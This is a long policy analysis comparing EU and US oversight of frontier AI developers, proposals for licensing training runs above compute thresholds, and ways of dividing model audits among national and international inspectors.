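The Office has many other duties for its size. In 2025 the Commission put its staff at more than 125, but some fund research or promote the use of AI. The rest write guidelines and codes of practice, coordinate the national authorities, supervise model providers around the world and now oversee products such as ChatGPT. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as its lead scientific adviser and can draw on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel's rules favour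 broad representation as well as skill. Each member state can have at most three nationals on the panel, and experts from outside Europe can hold at most a fifth of the seats, although many of the people who know frontier models best work in the United States.

A voluntary code of practice makes some of this work easier because signatories agree to show compliance in a common way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta has not, and Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The law still binds companies that haven't signed, but the Office has to examine their methods one by one.

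### State laws in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the binding rules come from the states. California acted first with SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require an outside audit. If an equally strict federal rule is ever adopted, the office can accept reports made under that rule. This is a form of reliance, in which one regulator uses another's work in place of its own.

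Two other California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern AI auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report misconduct. The original SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers' models. Under both designs, the state would have overseen the examiners and left them to assess the technology, so it would have needed fewer technical experts of its own.

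New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

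These laws fit the earlier prediction that a home government will accept inexpensive precautions but resist costly ones. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill that would have required safeguards before training began and annual outside audits. He signed SB 53 a year later, after legislators had dropped the audits. Illinois, which has far less of the industry to lose, adopted an audit requirement. Three states are too few to confirm the prediction, and other factors also shaped the politics in each, but a federation does seem to give affected states some freedom to be stricter than the home state.

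### The federal testing body and the White House accord

The federal government's main testers work in the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). This testing depended on voluntary agreements with developers, who often gave the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards so that its staff could see what the models could do.

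The White House removed the centre's new director in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

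The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has little funding now. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year.

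According to Newsday (2026), the executive order of June 2026 lets the government spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks, but only if the developer agrees. The administration finished its testing framework in August and still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a model had to do to pass, or whether there was a pass mark.

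The government has nevertheless blocked models. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision on Mythos and Fable to a contest among the president's advisers, in which the centre's tests seem to have had little influence. For a developer, such a decision can have the same effect as being refused a licence to release a model. But a licensing system would have published criteria, so the developer would know in advance what evidence to provide.

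On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

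### The dispute over pre-emption

The US Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme, so Congress could displace the state laws on frontier AI with a single act, which is called pre-emption. It has not done so, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

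The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), states could still enforce general laws against fraud and decide where data centres go under the plan, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development".

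None of this has overturned a state law on frontier models, but pressure can still lead states to narrow their laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a narrower law based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

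A June 2026 draft bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for regular audits of large developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The federal testing centre would have overseen the audit system with $300 million over three years. This would have combined technical skill and legal authority at the federal level, as the AI Act does in Brussels.

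The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and requires reports of safety incidents and reviews by independent verification organisations. Section 9(b) would bar states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so a state could not require stricter audits.

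The politics changed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which, like the common minimum in the chatbot example, would leave a state law in force if it protected people more than the federal one. But someone would have to decide which law protects people more, which is hard when one requires more frequent audits and the other deeper ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

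*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December in which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed a division close to subsidiarity. States would handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wanted one standard that companies could follow in all 50 states. Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, so the state laws are likely to remain the main binding rules on American developers for some time.

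### The two systems by task

The table compares who does each task for frontier models as of early December 2026.

| Task | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards and thresholds | EU law, with guidelines and a voluntary code from the AI Office | Laws in California, New York and Illinois; federal standards are voluntary |
| Granting licences | Nobody | Nobody, though the federal government has blocked finished models with export controls |
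| Gathering audit evidence | Developers test and report; the AI Office can demand documents and run evaluations | Developers test and report; the federal centre tests by agreement; independent auditors under Illinois law from 2028 |
| Judging the evidence | AI Office, with advice from the Scientific Panel | State officials under state law; federal officials informally before a release |
| Imposing penalties | Commission, subject to the EU courts | Mainly state attorneys general, through the courts |
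| Responding to incidents | Developers report to the AI Office, which can order corrective steps | Developers report to state offices; federal action is improvised |

The EU column contains hardly any national authorities because the Union has centralised nearly all oversight of frontier models. Its division between EU and national authorities matters mainly for the products that other companies build on those models. In the American column, almost every task involves more than one level, and the people who judge the evidence seldom gathered it themselves.

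### Where the expertise is

The AI Office can act directly on its experts' findings, because the law that created it also gives it power over developers. In the United States, technical ability and legal power are held by different bodies. The American centre can find a dangerous flaw, but neither the developer nor the rest of the government has to act on the finding. California can punish a developer that breaks its published safety plan, but it has no comparable laboratory to test whether the plan is adequate.

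The European record favours placing scarce experts in a central body rather than national ones, at least for overseeing models. The AI Office in Brussels sent out its first requests within a month of gaining its powers, while many of the 27 member states were late even to choose an authority. The comparison is a little unfair to the states, since the AI Office already existed when its deadline came and most governments had to pass a law first. But the need for 27 separate legislative processes is one drawback of assigning a task to national bodies, and an international arrangement that relied on national regulators would need many more.

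Placing oversight at a higher level of government does not guarantee good work, however. Neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor the American centre has direct regulatory powers, but the British institute has about six times the American centre's funding by Transformer's count and about eight times by the Associated Press's. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. Money and political standing seem to explain that difference better than the level of government does, since both bodies are national.

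Concentrating expertise in one body also lets a single political decision silence that body. In June 2026, one instruction ended the American centre's public reports. The state laws survived that year because the White House could not repeal them. The Union's oversight of models has less protection of this kind. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. If such threats persuaded the Commission to enforce the model rules less strictly, a national authority could send it a request but could not open a case under those rules.

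States can also use outside expertise, as Illinois plans to do through independent auditors, which would let a government with few specialists impose a demanding check. But Fiefia told the December panel that Utah legislators were still looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors, and Schruers said that lawmakers first had to define what an audit should measure. A state would also still need enough expertise of its own to judge the auditors' work.

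### What a treaty body would lack

The AI Office supervises companies on behalf of 27 countries, but it does so within a legal order that no treaty organisation has, which limits its value as a model for a world regulator. An EU regulation binds companies directly and takes precedence over conflicting national law. The Commission can fine a company without asking its government. If a member state fails to name an authority, the Commission can sue it in a court that can impose penalties on the state. An international AI body would probably have to ask each government to do these things, and a dissatisfied government could leave.

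The United States resembles a treaty arrangement even less than the European Union does. Federal statutes override state law, federal courts settle disputes, and no state can withdraw. The states also share one national security establishment. A federal inspector who learns how a Californian company trains its models doesn't work for a foreign government, so the conflict between deep audits and secrecy barely arises between the federal government and California.

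For these reasons, the successes of either system are a poor guide to what a treaty body could achieve, but their failures are more informative. If many EU members were late to name an authority under a binding law enforceable in court, countries under a looser treaty would probably be later still. And if the United States could not connect its testers to a decision-maker within one government, an international laboratory whose findings dozens of governments were free to ignore would face the same problem on a larger scale.

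The European case also provides almost no evidence on the hardest question, which is whether governments will let an outside body restrain their own leading companies. Most of the frontier developers that the AI Office supervises are American, so European governments have given the EU power mainly over other countries' companies. Mistral, which is French, is the obvious exception, and a serious case against it would show how France reacts when its own company is at risk. A world body would face that situation from its first day, because the companies it most needed to restrain would be based in its most powerful member states.

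## Who grants permission to train

Plans for licensing frontier training have not yet been put into practice. They would license similar things but differ over who should make the final decision, from a single national regulator to a pair of inspectors, one American and one Chinese, on site at the data centre.

### What a government could license

Trager and colleagues propose separate licences for developers, for data centres above a certain size (they suggest 1,000 data-centre-quality chips), and for model projects whose training run exceeds a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. A model project covers one model from training to release. National governments would issue all three licences, though an international standard could require them to.

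To get a project licence, a developer would tell the regulator in advance how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which hardware. The developer or a third party would assess the risks, and the regulator would need a technical way to check that the training run took place on the hardware named in the application. The regulator would also control access to the finished model. For example, it could demand safeguards against theft of the model's parameters, or against customers retraining it for forbidden purposes.

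*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the application could include a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. Builders and operators of nuclear power plants already have to write them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two positions among experts on who should have to prove what. The first is that officials will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and so will need very convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. The second is that the developer should have to give positive evidence of safety. A licence fits the second position better, because an applicant who leaves the regulator unsure does not get one.

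To get a developer licence, a company would have to show that its systems are secure, that it follows official guidance on sharing models and that it has obeyed the rules in the past. The regulator would have to avoid penalising new companies for having no record. The security condition could be very demanding. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Companies at that level can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. If a regulator had required that level then, it would have halted every frontier training run.

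The data-centre licence is the main defence against developers who never apply for their own. An operator would have to turn away unlicensed developers and projects, account for every advanced chip it bought, and report any customer that was training a frontier model. Suppose an unlicensed company rents 20,000 chips and claims to be running a weather model. The operator must ask for the company's licence if the work looks like frontier training, and thousands of chips working together for weeks would be hard to overlook. If the operator helps to hide the run, it risks losing its own licence. Belfield also describes a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. The challenges don't reveal the content of the work, but a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run.

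A developer could still train in a data centre too small to need a licence, so the size limit has to match the training threshold. If T is the training threshold, R is the speed of the largest unlicensed site and u is the share of that speed a run uses, the site would reach the threshold in a time of T/(R × u). An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second. With u at 50%, a site with just under 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Trager and colleagues offered their two figures only as examples, but using both would leave a large gap.

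Two later plans make it much harder to complete a restricted training run on unlicensed or unmonitored hardware. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's design for national regulators, requires a compute licence above 10^17 operations per second and a training licence above 10^25 FLOP. A site just under the first limit would need more than six years to reach the second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An unmonitored cluster would need about four years for such a run. A developer could shorten these times by splitting the work among many small sites, so the draft agreement also forbids owners to network small clusters into a large one.

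Governments could divide the process differently. In an example from *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them, then another to release it. Smith also considers requiring only a release licence, with conditions on how the company had trained the model. This would save a step, but the review would come too late if thieves took the model during training. ControlAI adds a licence for companies that build applications on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable. Automatic approval matters because there are far more such companies than frontier developers.

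### National licences under national rules

In a purely national system, the developer applies to its own country's regulator. The regulator checks the application against national law, perhaps with advice from outside assessors, and grants the licence, grants it with conditions or refuses it. A developer that is refused can usually appeal to a national court. Other governments have no part in the process, even if most of the possible harm would fall on their citizens.

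ControlAI's proposal comes closest to this arrangement. It would turn AI safety institutes into independent regulators with the power to license, so the staff who test models could also stop them. Developers would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. A board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. Some capabilities, such as improving other AI systems, would be illegal in models of any size. Many countries could copy the design, but each country's regulator would still make its own decisions.

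Appeals would probably make such a system more lenient over time. A developer refused a licence has a strong reason to go to court, but if the regulator wrongly grants one, the people most at risk may live abroad and have no right to sue. Courts would therefore correct excessive strictness more often than excessive leniency, which would add to the home state's existing reasons to favour its own companies.

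### National licences under a common minimum

If states agree on an international minimum, the developer still applies to its national regulator and appeals to a national court. But the regulator has to apply the common standard as well as its own law, and it may be stricter than the standard but not more lenient.

In the certification plan by Trager and colleagues, national officials handle individual applications. Belfield would involve the international body more closely. National regulators would first require companies to notify them of a frontier training run, then to submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually to wait for approval. An International AI Agency would help states harmonise these rules and would monitor firms and data centres, possibly with its own inspectors. Belfield describes the two designs as points on a spectrum. In both, a developer can start training without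 the international body's consent.

The common minimum would give affected states a basis for complaint that they lack under purely national rules. But they could complain only after the regulator had decided, and a training run may finish in weeks. States could agree to announce each application some time before the decision, without publishing technical details, so that others could object in time to influence it.

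Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, AI safety institutes in different countries would set a compute threshold together. The institutes or other public bodies would evaluate models above that threshold during development, with deep access and at intervals the institutes approved. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure the developer paused.

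Under a licensing system, a developer has to wait for approval, but under the treaty it could apparently continue until the institutes objected. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but the treaty requires a pause only if they determine that it is not, so it is unclear what happens if an institute is unsure. The treaty also does not specify what happens if the British institute finds a risk unacceptable and the American one disagrees. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to conduct the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would often have to accept the home institute's results. Without a rule for disagreements, the home state could still end up deciding.

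### Licences that need foreign consent

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the final decision away from the home state. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think building it with current methods would probably be catastrophic. The draft therefore bans training above 10^24 FLOP rather than licensing frontier models. It requires permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and allows smaller runs without oversight.

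For these medium-sized runs, the developer's government first sends a Coalition Technical Body a report containing all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. Staff can examine this material only under supervision, with a record of what they open. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the site and check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training starts, and either can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model's behaviour is worrying.

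A refused company would probably need its own government to take up the case, since the draft's dispute process is for member states. That government would then be arguing with one of the two powers that control the treaty's Executive Council. "International consent" in this draft means the consent of the United States and China, so an Indian company that wanted to train a modest model in India would need approval from both, and the Indian regulator's approval would not be enough.

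Other plans would let an international laboratory train models that private companies may not. According to Scholefield and colleagues, one such plan would reserve training runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Their own treaty has no exemption for such a laboratory. This is sensible, because an international body that both trained models and approved training would be judging its own applications.

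The table compares the five plans. In the plan by Scholefield and colleagues, the decision is whether to stop a run.

| Plan | Threshold | Who decides on a run | Who revises the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | National regulator | The regulator's board |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, as an example | National regulator, under international standards | International standard-setter, with national regulators |
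| Belfield | 10^26 FLOP, the figure common in 2024 | National regulator, with international monitoring | National regulators, harmonised through an international agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to AI safety institutes | AI safety institutes; states carry out the pause | AI safety institutes |
| Scher and colleagues | Permission from 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

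### A run in two countries

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a Norwegian data centre. Canada controls the developer licence, because the company's managers and records are there. Norway controls the data-centre licence. Either could claim the project licence, since a Canadian company plans the run but the computation happens in Norway. Canada's regulator is better placed to judge the plan because it can question the people who wrote it, while Norway's regulator can check that the hardware matches the application.

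If Canada refuses the project, the Norwegian operator should turn the company away, but it has to only if Norwegian law forbids hosting a project that lacks a Canadian licence. If the law requires only a Norwegian licence, the company could set up a subsidiary in Oslo and apply there. The data-centre rule therefore works across borders only when host states agree to honour a home state's refusal.

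If Canada approves the project but Norway objects, Norway can forbid the data centre to host it, and the company can look for a site in another country. If Canada refuses, the company can escape the refusal only by moving its headquarters, which is slower and more expensive than renting chips elsewhere. A host state's refusal is therefore weaker than a home state's, unless very few countries have large enough data centres.

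The run may also involve a third country if, for example, an engineer in India operates the chips remotely. For banned research that crosses borders in this way, the draft by Scher and colleagues makes each state responsible for the part that happens in its territory. A licensing treaty could use the same rule, and India would then have to forbid the engineer to work on a run that Canada had refused.

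An international minimum would leave these powers with Canada and Norway but stop either from offering weaker rules to attract the project. The MIRI draft would ban the run, which is 200 times its limit. Even a smaller run of 10^23 FLOP would need an American and a Chinese inspector in the Norwegian building, and approval from Canada and Norway would not replace the inspectors' approval.

### Setting the compute threshold

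A licence needs a threshold that developers can check before they start training. Companies can estimate training compute in advance, but they often learn what a model can do only after training it. Regulators can also trace compute through chips, buildings and electricity use. Scholefield and colleagues therefore describe a compute threshold as an initial filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

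The reviewed international proposals set thresholds from 10^21 FLOP, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10^25 FLOP. Among existing laws, the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and US state laws such as California's SB 53 use 10^26. These laws impose duties on developers without requiring a licence, which may explain why the international proposals, which have stricter controls, do not simply copy their thresholds. The proposals' designers are also more worried about catastrophe than most legislators are.

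Public figures for the largest current runs are scarce, so their size can only be estimated roughly. Belfield gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and considers a run 10,000 times larger possible by 2030. Steady growth between those points, about 3.7-fold a year, would put the largest run of 2026 near 10^27 FLOP. That is about ten times the threshold in the state laws, 100 times the one in the AI Act and 1,000 times the example threshold that Trager and colleagues gave in 2023. The lower thresholds would also cover many models well behind the frontier, since Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

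The rule must also specify which computation counts. Experts disagree about whether to include computation used after the main phase of training, which can make a model considerably more capable. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, because governments can prevent large modifications to the many powerful models that are already public, even though they cannot recall them.

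### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a given model falls tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, a ninth of a threshold fixed at 10^26, and about 4 × 10^23 after five years.

The largest runs are also growing, so regulators could have reason to raise the threshold as well as to lower it. Belfield expects it to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust it for better algorithms, which would lower it. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that followed the largest runs, growing 3.7-fold a year, would reach about 1.4 × 10^27 after two years. One that followed a fixed level of capability would fall to 1.1 × 10^25, less than a hundredth of that.

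Whether the licensing threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger the licence is meant to address. It should rise with the frontier if the concern is unknown dangers in models more powerful than any before. It should fall if the concern is a known danger, such as useful help with a pathogen, because that danger does not shrink when other companies build larger models. Governments with both concerns could use two thresholds, with a full licence at the frontier and a simpler test for known dangers below it.

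A compute threshold written into the main text of a treaty would be out of date before many states had ratified it. States should instead specify who can change the threshold and how quickly. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the 2023 treaty proposal would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while two researchers on compute thresholds suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. The AI Act leaves revisions to the AI Office, which can make them without a new law.

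The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States or China can veto it. When the two disagree, the old threshold returns, even though it becomes less suitable every month as algorithms become more efficient. The draft partly avoids this problem by restricting research into better algorithms, which would slow those gains. A licensing treaty that allowed such research could, for example, lower the threshold for known dangers by a factor of three each year unless members voted to keep it, so disagreement would no longer leave it out of date.

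Whoever revises the threshold needs to know how efficient the best methods are, and companies guard that information closely. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators could estimate efficiency from the compute a model used and its test scores, without learning the methods. A state could also recommend a new threshold to the international body without explaining why, as governments sometimes share intelligence without revealing how they obtained it. Other members would have less reason to trust such a recommendation, especially if the new threshold suited that state's own companies.

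### Objections to licensing

Licensing could protect the companies that already lead. Smith warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few firms, which can afford lawyers and security staff more easily than a new rival can. Belfield replies that only a few companies can pay for frontier training runs anyway, and that compliance would be a small part of the cost. This reply is convincing if the licensing threshold rises with the frontier, but weaker if the threshold falls as training becomes more efficient, because licensing would then gradually reach companies with much smaller budgets. In that case, a simpler procedure or public help with compliance costs would matter more.

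Delay is a more serious problem for a regulator of AI training than for most licensing bodies, since a three-month review would take longer than the 47-day run in the Norwegian example. Smith considers speed perhaps the most important quality of a licensing body and doubts that the US government has enough experts to provide it. But Belfield expects few applications at the frontier, with five to ten companies each doing one or two frontier runs a year, or five to 20 applications a year worldwide. Companies also plan these runs long in advance, so regulators could review the plans while the company prepared the hardware. Approving small changes in advance, as the MIRI draft does, would avoid a new application each time engineers adjusted the training. A low threshold would make delays harder to avoid by bringing in dozens more models.

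A government could also abuse its licensing power by delaying a critic's company, favouring a donor's or demanding changes to a model's political answers. Published criteria, written reasons and independent courts make this harder. The danger would remain without a licensing system, since a government can block models by other means, as the United States did with export controls. Giving the decision to foreign inspectors protects companies from their own government but exposes them to another one. Under the MIRI draft, China and the United States could each refuse applications from the other's companies during a trade dispute. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian abuse and leaked secrets, but think that continuing the race to superintelligence would be worse.

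Critics also object that compute is a poor measure of danger. The link between compute and capability is based on observation and could weaken, and a small model trained on specialised biological data might be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. Supporters of compute thresholds generally concede that the measure is imperfect but argue that the alternatives are harder to use. Scholefield and colleagues report that there is no standard measure of training data quality and that a model's design is hard to quantify. PauseAI, a campaign group, adds expected capabilities to its threshold but admits that they are hard to predict. Compute therefore works better as a reason to examine a project than as a reason to refuse it. ControlAI's ban on certain capabilities at any size would cover some of the small models that a compute threshold misses, provided regulators could find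 them.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the regulator has little evidence when a developer applies, because there is no model to test yet. Tests of finished models are also limited, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The best available answer is to grant permission in stages. The first licence would depend mainly on security, the developer's record and its plans for stopping, all of which a regulator can check before training. The developer would then need permission to continue at agreed points during the run, as test results came in. This would put the hardest decisions in the middle of a very expensive project, when the company would have the most to lose and its home government would be under the most pressure to let it finish.

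## Who examines the developer

A regulator that grants permission in stages needs test results at each stage, but it does not have to produce them all itself. One body can design an audit, another can collect the evidence and a third can judge it, because each step has different requirements.

Testing whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen involves designers, collectors and judges. The designers choose the tasks, decide what tools and how many attempts the model gets, and set the score that should cause alarm. They need biologists and engineers, but they can develop the test on an openly available model without seeing any developer's secrets. The collectors run the test on the real model, which requires access to it and a good deal of engineering. The judges decide whether the score shows a danger, whether to order more tests and what the developer must change. They need to understand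 the results and have no stake in them.

An international panel could therefore design the test, the developer's home state could run it, and affected states could help judge the result. The main weakness of this division is that the judges depend on whoever collects the evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, acted as a separate judge when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. Such a reviewer can reject a weak argument, but it needs access to the company to collect better evidence.

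### Public bodies and private auditors

Governments already divide these steps in other industries. Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio-frequency devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms.

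Stein and colleagues rated each industry on up to seven conditions, with one point for low, two for medium and three for high. Four of the conditions make an audit "critical": uncertain risks, great potential harm to outsiders, high costs of checking a company's claims, and sensitive information. The others are market concentration, the rarity of the auditors' skills and public attention. Some of their measures are rough. For instance, they used salaries to estimate the rarity of skills and the number of news search results to estimate public attention.

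Public bodies generally did more of the auditing in industries where audits were critical and there were few large firms. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 points and aviation 2.43, while company accounts and radio devices each averaged 1.43. At nuclear plants, public bodies collect cybersecurity evidence alongside the companies' own staff and judge it themselves. Private auditors do most of the work on company accounts, where there are far more firms to audit and the information is less sensitive.

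Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for choosing an auditor. A government first asks how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body should conduct it or appoint a specialist to do so, rather than let the company choose the auditor. The government then asks who has, or could acquire, the necessary staff, skills and access, and how many audits there will be. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that best fits those answers.

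For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in white-box and grey-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. The team could include officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors could do governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box tests, while a public body accredited them and punished poor work. Public bodies might manage their share because so few companies train frontier models, though Stein and colleagues expect a large jurisdiction to need hundreds of auditing staff.

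The procedure gives a less definite answer than these recommendations suggest. Stein and colleagues score advanced AI between 1.7 and 2.86, from below power-grid cybersecurity to above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks the risks are modest could therefore use the same procedure to justify leaving nearly everything to private auditors. A government has to estimate the danger before it chooses an auditor, even though it wants the audit partly to find out how great the danger is.

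The comparison does not measure performance, so Stein and colleagues have to assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. They cite the Enron scandal, in which financial auditors withheld information, as an example of how a common arrangement can still fail. They also leave out enforcement after the audit.

These papers consider one jurisdiction at a time, which is their most important limit for international oversight. A government can give its own inspectors security clearances and prosecute them if they leak. An American developer would not accept a Chinese official on the same terms, even though the official also works for a public body.

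### What an inspector could carry home

A deep audit can reveal weaknesses, such as a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, and methods, such as how a company gets more capability from the same number of chips. A leaked weakness is dangerous until the developer fixes it, while a rival gains a lasting benefit from a leaked method. Guards can stop an inspector from leaving with the model's parameters, which fill very large files, but a training method may be simple enough to memorise.

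Inspectors could avoid the problem if the secret information were irrelevant to safety, but the best recent evidence suggests that secret and safety-relevant information overlap heavily. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with deep access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. A study of research speed is bound to touch on research methods, so the overlap is probably smaller for other subjects, such as biological knowledge, that can be tested without touching on them.

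Even American companies and private evaluators have trouble agreeing on access. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies worry that evaluators will take proprietary information to competitors. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. A developer would presumably want stricter rules for inspectors from a rival state, whose government might reward them for breaking the rules.

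National inspectors are the easiest to trust with secrets. The home state can vet them and punish them for leaks, so it can let them see the model's internal workings. But they answer to a government that wants its companies to succeed, and foreigners must rely on that government's account of what the inspectors found.

International inspectors would be more credible abroad, but each would still have a nationality and most would eventually look for another job, so they might leak secrets to their own governments or future employers. An international body could dismiss an inspector who leaked, but it would need a state to prosecute, and the inspector's own state might be the one that benefited. The developer's home state would therefore probably limit what international inspectors could see, leaving them with little access despite their expertise.

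A mixed team can reduce the problem by dividing the work. Suppose an international body keeps a large library of tests. On the day of the audit, its inspectors draw some at random, and inspectors from the home state run them on the model. The international inspectors see the scores but not the parameters or the training code. The developer cannot prepare for particular tests because nobody knows in advance which will be drawn.

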